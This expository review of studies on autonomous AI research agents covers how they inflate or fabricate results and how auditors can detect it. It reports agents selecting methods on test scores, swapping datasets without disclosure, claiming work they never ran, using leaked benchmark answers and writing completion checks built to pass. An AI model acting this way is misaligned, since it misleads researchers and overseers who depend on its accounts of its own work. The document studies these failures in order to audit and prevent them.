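An internal ranking can help researchers decide what to test next, but they can't treat a high rank as a probability of being right. To find out whether high-ranked candidates succeed more often, researchers have to test both high-ranked and low-ranked candidates on new evidence, without telling the testers which are which. The comparison also has to be large, because if four of ten high-ranked candidates succeed and one of ten low-ranked candidates does, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

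### Two systems that selected on test results

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from idea to paper. They invented a task so that the systems could not rely on remembered results. In this task, a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

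The researchers first asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets for evaluating its method. In 82% of the runs where Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered. AI Scientist v2 chose about evenly among five levels of difficulty, but when the instructions included the best earlier score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

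The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random to detect training on test data. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. However, in five of 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or generated its own, and in four of those it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of 20 runs. Some of the papers didn't disclose the change, so a reader would have taken the scores as results on the original task.

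In another test, the researchers gave both systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and placed label errors so that one measure made the results look better. They found no sign that either system deliberately chose that measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

The last experiment did detect selection based on test scores. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between methods and keep the test data for one final evaluation. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, and the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. Each system's selection mechanism chose among the candidates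 ten times per project, with the original scores and with the reversed ones.

| Candidate chosen (% of 200 trials) | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

Only the test scores differed between the two versions, so they must have caused the change. The 200 trials came from 20 projects, so the published p-values are too small, but a rise from 0% to 49% is hard to explain by chance.

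The experiment shows that the systems select on test results, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates a reported score. The inflation depends heavily on the size of the test set and grows with the number of candidates. If five equally good methods each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the highest score will overstate the true accuracy by about 0.5 points on 10,000 test items and 4.7 points on 100. Developers can remove this inflation by hiding test results from the selection mechanism until the choice is final.

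### What logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues then asked whether an auditor could detect these four problems. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, read either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Evidence | Correct verdicts | Problems detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
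| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. Access to logs and code raised its detection of selection on test results from 32% to 67%, while false alarms barely changed (25% and 27%). The improvement makes sense because the paper omits the discarded runs that would reveal the selection.

Even with full access, an alarm is only a reason to check the project more closely. If 10% of projects had a given problem, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 projects and wrongly flag 27, so only 22% of its alarms would be right. The researchers inserted some of the problems by hand, including the training on test data, and edited the logs to match. Problems in real projects may leave less obvious traces.

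### Inflation and fabrication in 135 papers

Tests on newer agents found a different set of problems. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists supplied 15 research directions and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, and GPT-6-Astra judged each submission for integrity, completeness and scientific success. None of the 135 submissions passed all three, and 114 failed on integrity.

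These failures include both inflated results, which come from real work, and fabricated ones, which describe work or results that never existed. The researchers' categories only partly separate the two.

| Problem | Submissions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | Unclear |
| Numbers contradict the records | 85 | Unclear |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Closest to fabrication |
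| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Inflation |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Inflation |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Inflation if the baseline looks worse than it was |
| Fixed values presented as computed results | 2 | Fabrication |

A submission can appear in several rows, so the two rows closest to fabrication cover between 68 and 70 submissions, and the three closest to inflation cover between 23 and 59. Fabrication seems more common by this count, but the integrity standard was strict. A submission failed if it failed a single criterion, and some false claims were minor, such as reporting ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

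In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where the false numbers came from. Human annotators checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions against the agents' files. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 matched a value in the files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one case, a paper reported the baseline's score as the new method's. The other six had no source in the files, but they may not have been invented, since an agent can compute a number without saving it.

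An auditor has to find the run that produced a number. A program that only checked whether the number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95% of unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the result files. It certified 85 numbers, of which 78 had the right source. Most of the numbers it could not certify were also correct, so failure to certify a number is not evidence that it is wrong.

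Careless errors should make a result look worse about as often as they make it look better, so a misplaced number isn't necessarily inflated. An auditor should record the direction of each error, which neither study reports. An excess of errors that make results look better would suggest that the agent, or someone using it, had selected among them.

Selecting the best runs can inflate a result even when every reported number is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study called InnovationEval in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Once the researcher removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. A check that traced each number to its run would have passed these results, so the log has to include the runs that were not submitted.

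The count of 114 failures also depends on the judge and its standard. GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents, and it had the best integrity record, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions, it also rated those from OpenAI's models as the cleanest, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the ranking. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while the official judge passed 6.

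The agents had opportunities to find their own errors because Lee and colleagues set no time limit and restarted them up to five times to review their work. When the researchers read 64 of the agents' logs, they found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

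### Reviewers that ran the code

Checks work better when the reviewer runs the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall in which 936 agents from 35 human laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, mostly small experiments on language models, and reviewing one another's work. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

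Reviewers who read only the text did much worse. In a journal that the agents ran themselves, these reviewers found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions discussed the limitation. The objection therefore did little to help the editor distinguish faulty drafts from corrected ones.

For comparison, a guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. This showed which criticisms mattered, which reading them would not have done. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%).

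Running or inspecting code exposed both inflation and fabrication. The journal's editor, also an agent, found a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, which is close to fabrication. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant. Maier doesn't give a total for either problem, so we can't tell from the study which was more common.

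The agents were less reliable at interpreting correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Recomputing a number can't detect this error or a misleading measurement. Many of the agents also used the same families of models and had the same blind spots.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the study found the agents' research more rigorous than humans' but with far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour calls for caution because it comes from two language models that rated the papers' text, and Maier reports that all 21 text-only judges in a separate check failed a simple test with scrambled words. The overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replication.

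### Making agents look for refutations

The guest editor's experiment resembles a proposal in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. The paper bases its proposal on a difference between software and empirical science. A coding agent can run its program, and each failed test rules out a wrong solution. An agent that analyses existing data can keep changing the model or the sample, but these changes mostly add plausible explanations that only new experiments can reliably rule out.

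Agents also make it easier to try to refute a claim. Researchers used to skip extra checks because they took time, but an agent can produce a hundred critical analyses as easily as a hundred supportive ones. The paper therefore proposes that every claim come with the best attempt to refute it. Authors would submit an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to break its main conclusion. A claim would count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

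In a demonstration of the danger, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded. The first estimated that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 additional units of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported a rise of 0.0005 points per single unit.

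The second agent's result does not contradict the first agent's, although a reader who saw only "significant" and "not significant" would think that it did. Per 10 units, the second agent estimated a rise of 0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.060. Its analysis was less precise, but the interval includes the first agent's estimate.

The example also shows a weakness in the proposal, because an agent told to refute a claim can select its analyses too. If a real effect faces 20 independent tests, each with 80% power, the chance that at least one fails to find it is about 99%. If one failure counted as a refutation, almost every such effect would be rejected. The user should therefore fix the list of checks in advance, state what result would count against the claim, and report every result. POPPER, for example, combines all its test results before reaching a verdict. The user can also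 include some claims known to be true, to measure how often the critic wrongly rejects them.

### Does publication bias multiply?

A critic that searches the literature may find few refutations because journals publish fewer negative results. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI research systems amplify this bias. The argument starts from the "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at about 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points.

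Each stage of the system then adds its own bias. Chauhan gives retrieval a factor of 1.4 because searches find supportive papers more easily. Summarizing gets 1.3 because models turn mixed evidence into a confident summary, and automated review gets 1.2 because it favors fluent, positive claims. Multiplied together, the three factors come to about 2.18.

The mechanism is plausible, but the number has little support. Chauhan chose the factors from related research and did not measure them on any AI research system. The retrieval factor rests partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. That difference is publication bias, which the null result gap already includes. The reviewing factor rests partly on judges' preference for the first of two answers, which favours positive claims only if they tend to come first.

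The calculation also assumes its conclusion, because every factor has to be at least 1 and so no stage can reduce the bias. Chauhan's more cautious settings give products of 1.52 and 1.33, but they have the same restriction. A system that searched specifically for failed replications might have a retrieval factor below 1.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the stages are independent. Chauhan suggests that the biases reinforce one another, which would make the true figure higher than the product. But the biases could also overlap, which would make it lower. For example, if retrieval has already removed the negative studies, the summary has no mixed evidence left to present as consistent.

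It is also unclear what the 2.18 multiplies. Multiplying the psychology gap of 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, so Chauhan calls the result an index. If the factor multiplied the odds that a claim appears successful, psychology's 92% would rise to 96%, and the gap would grow only from 56 to 60 points. In a field where half the published results were positive, the same factor would raise that share to 69%.

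*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a related danger, in which using AI suppresses null results. In the model, a field should rely less on AI as this suppression gets stronger. The suppression rate of 0.85 is only illustrative, so it doesn't show how strong the bias is in practice. In the society of 936 agents, negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. A system's rewards can therefore counteract the bias, at least when the system reports its own experiments.

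Developers could measure the factors directly by giving a system a collection of papers on claims that later replicated and claims that did not, then recording the share of positive evidence after each stage. Even if every factor were 1, the system would still miss null results that nobody published.

### An audit sequence

An auditor can apply these lessons to a single claim in the following order.

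1. Write down the exact claim and find the run, code version and data behind each number. Record whether any error makes the claim look better or worse.
2. Count the candidates at every stage, including discarded runs, and compare the log with computing bills and the original plan. If the records are incomplete, treat the amount of selection as unknown.
3. List every person, model or program that saw test results before the final choice. If any of them influenced that choice, the test data no longer count as held out.
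4. Rerun the code from the raw data, and check that the paper describes what the code does.
5. Run the unchanged analysis on fresh data. If there are none, use the replay correction where its assumptions hold, and run the whole system on null data to estimate its false-positive rate.
6. Give a judge with independent evidence a fixed list of possible refutations, including measurement errors that a rerun would repeat. Report every result.
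7. Restate the claim so that it goes no further than the surviving evidence, and publish the number of candidates beside it.
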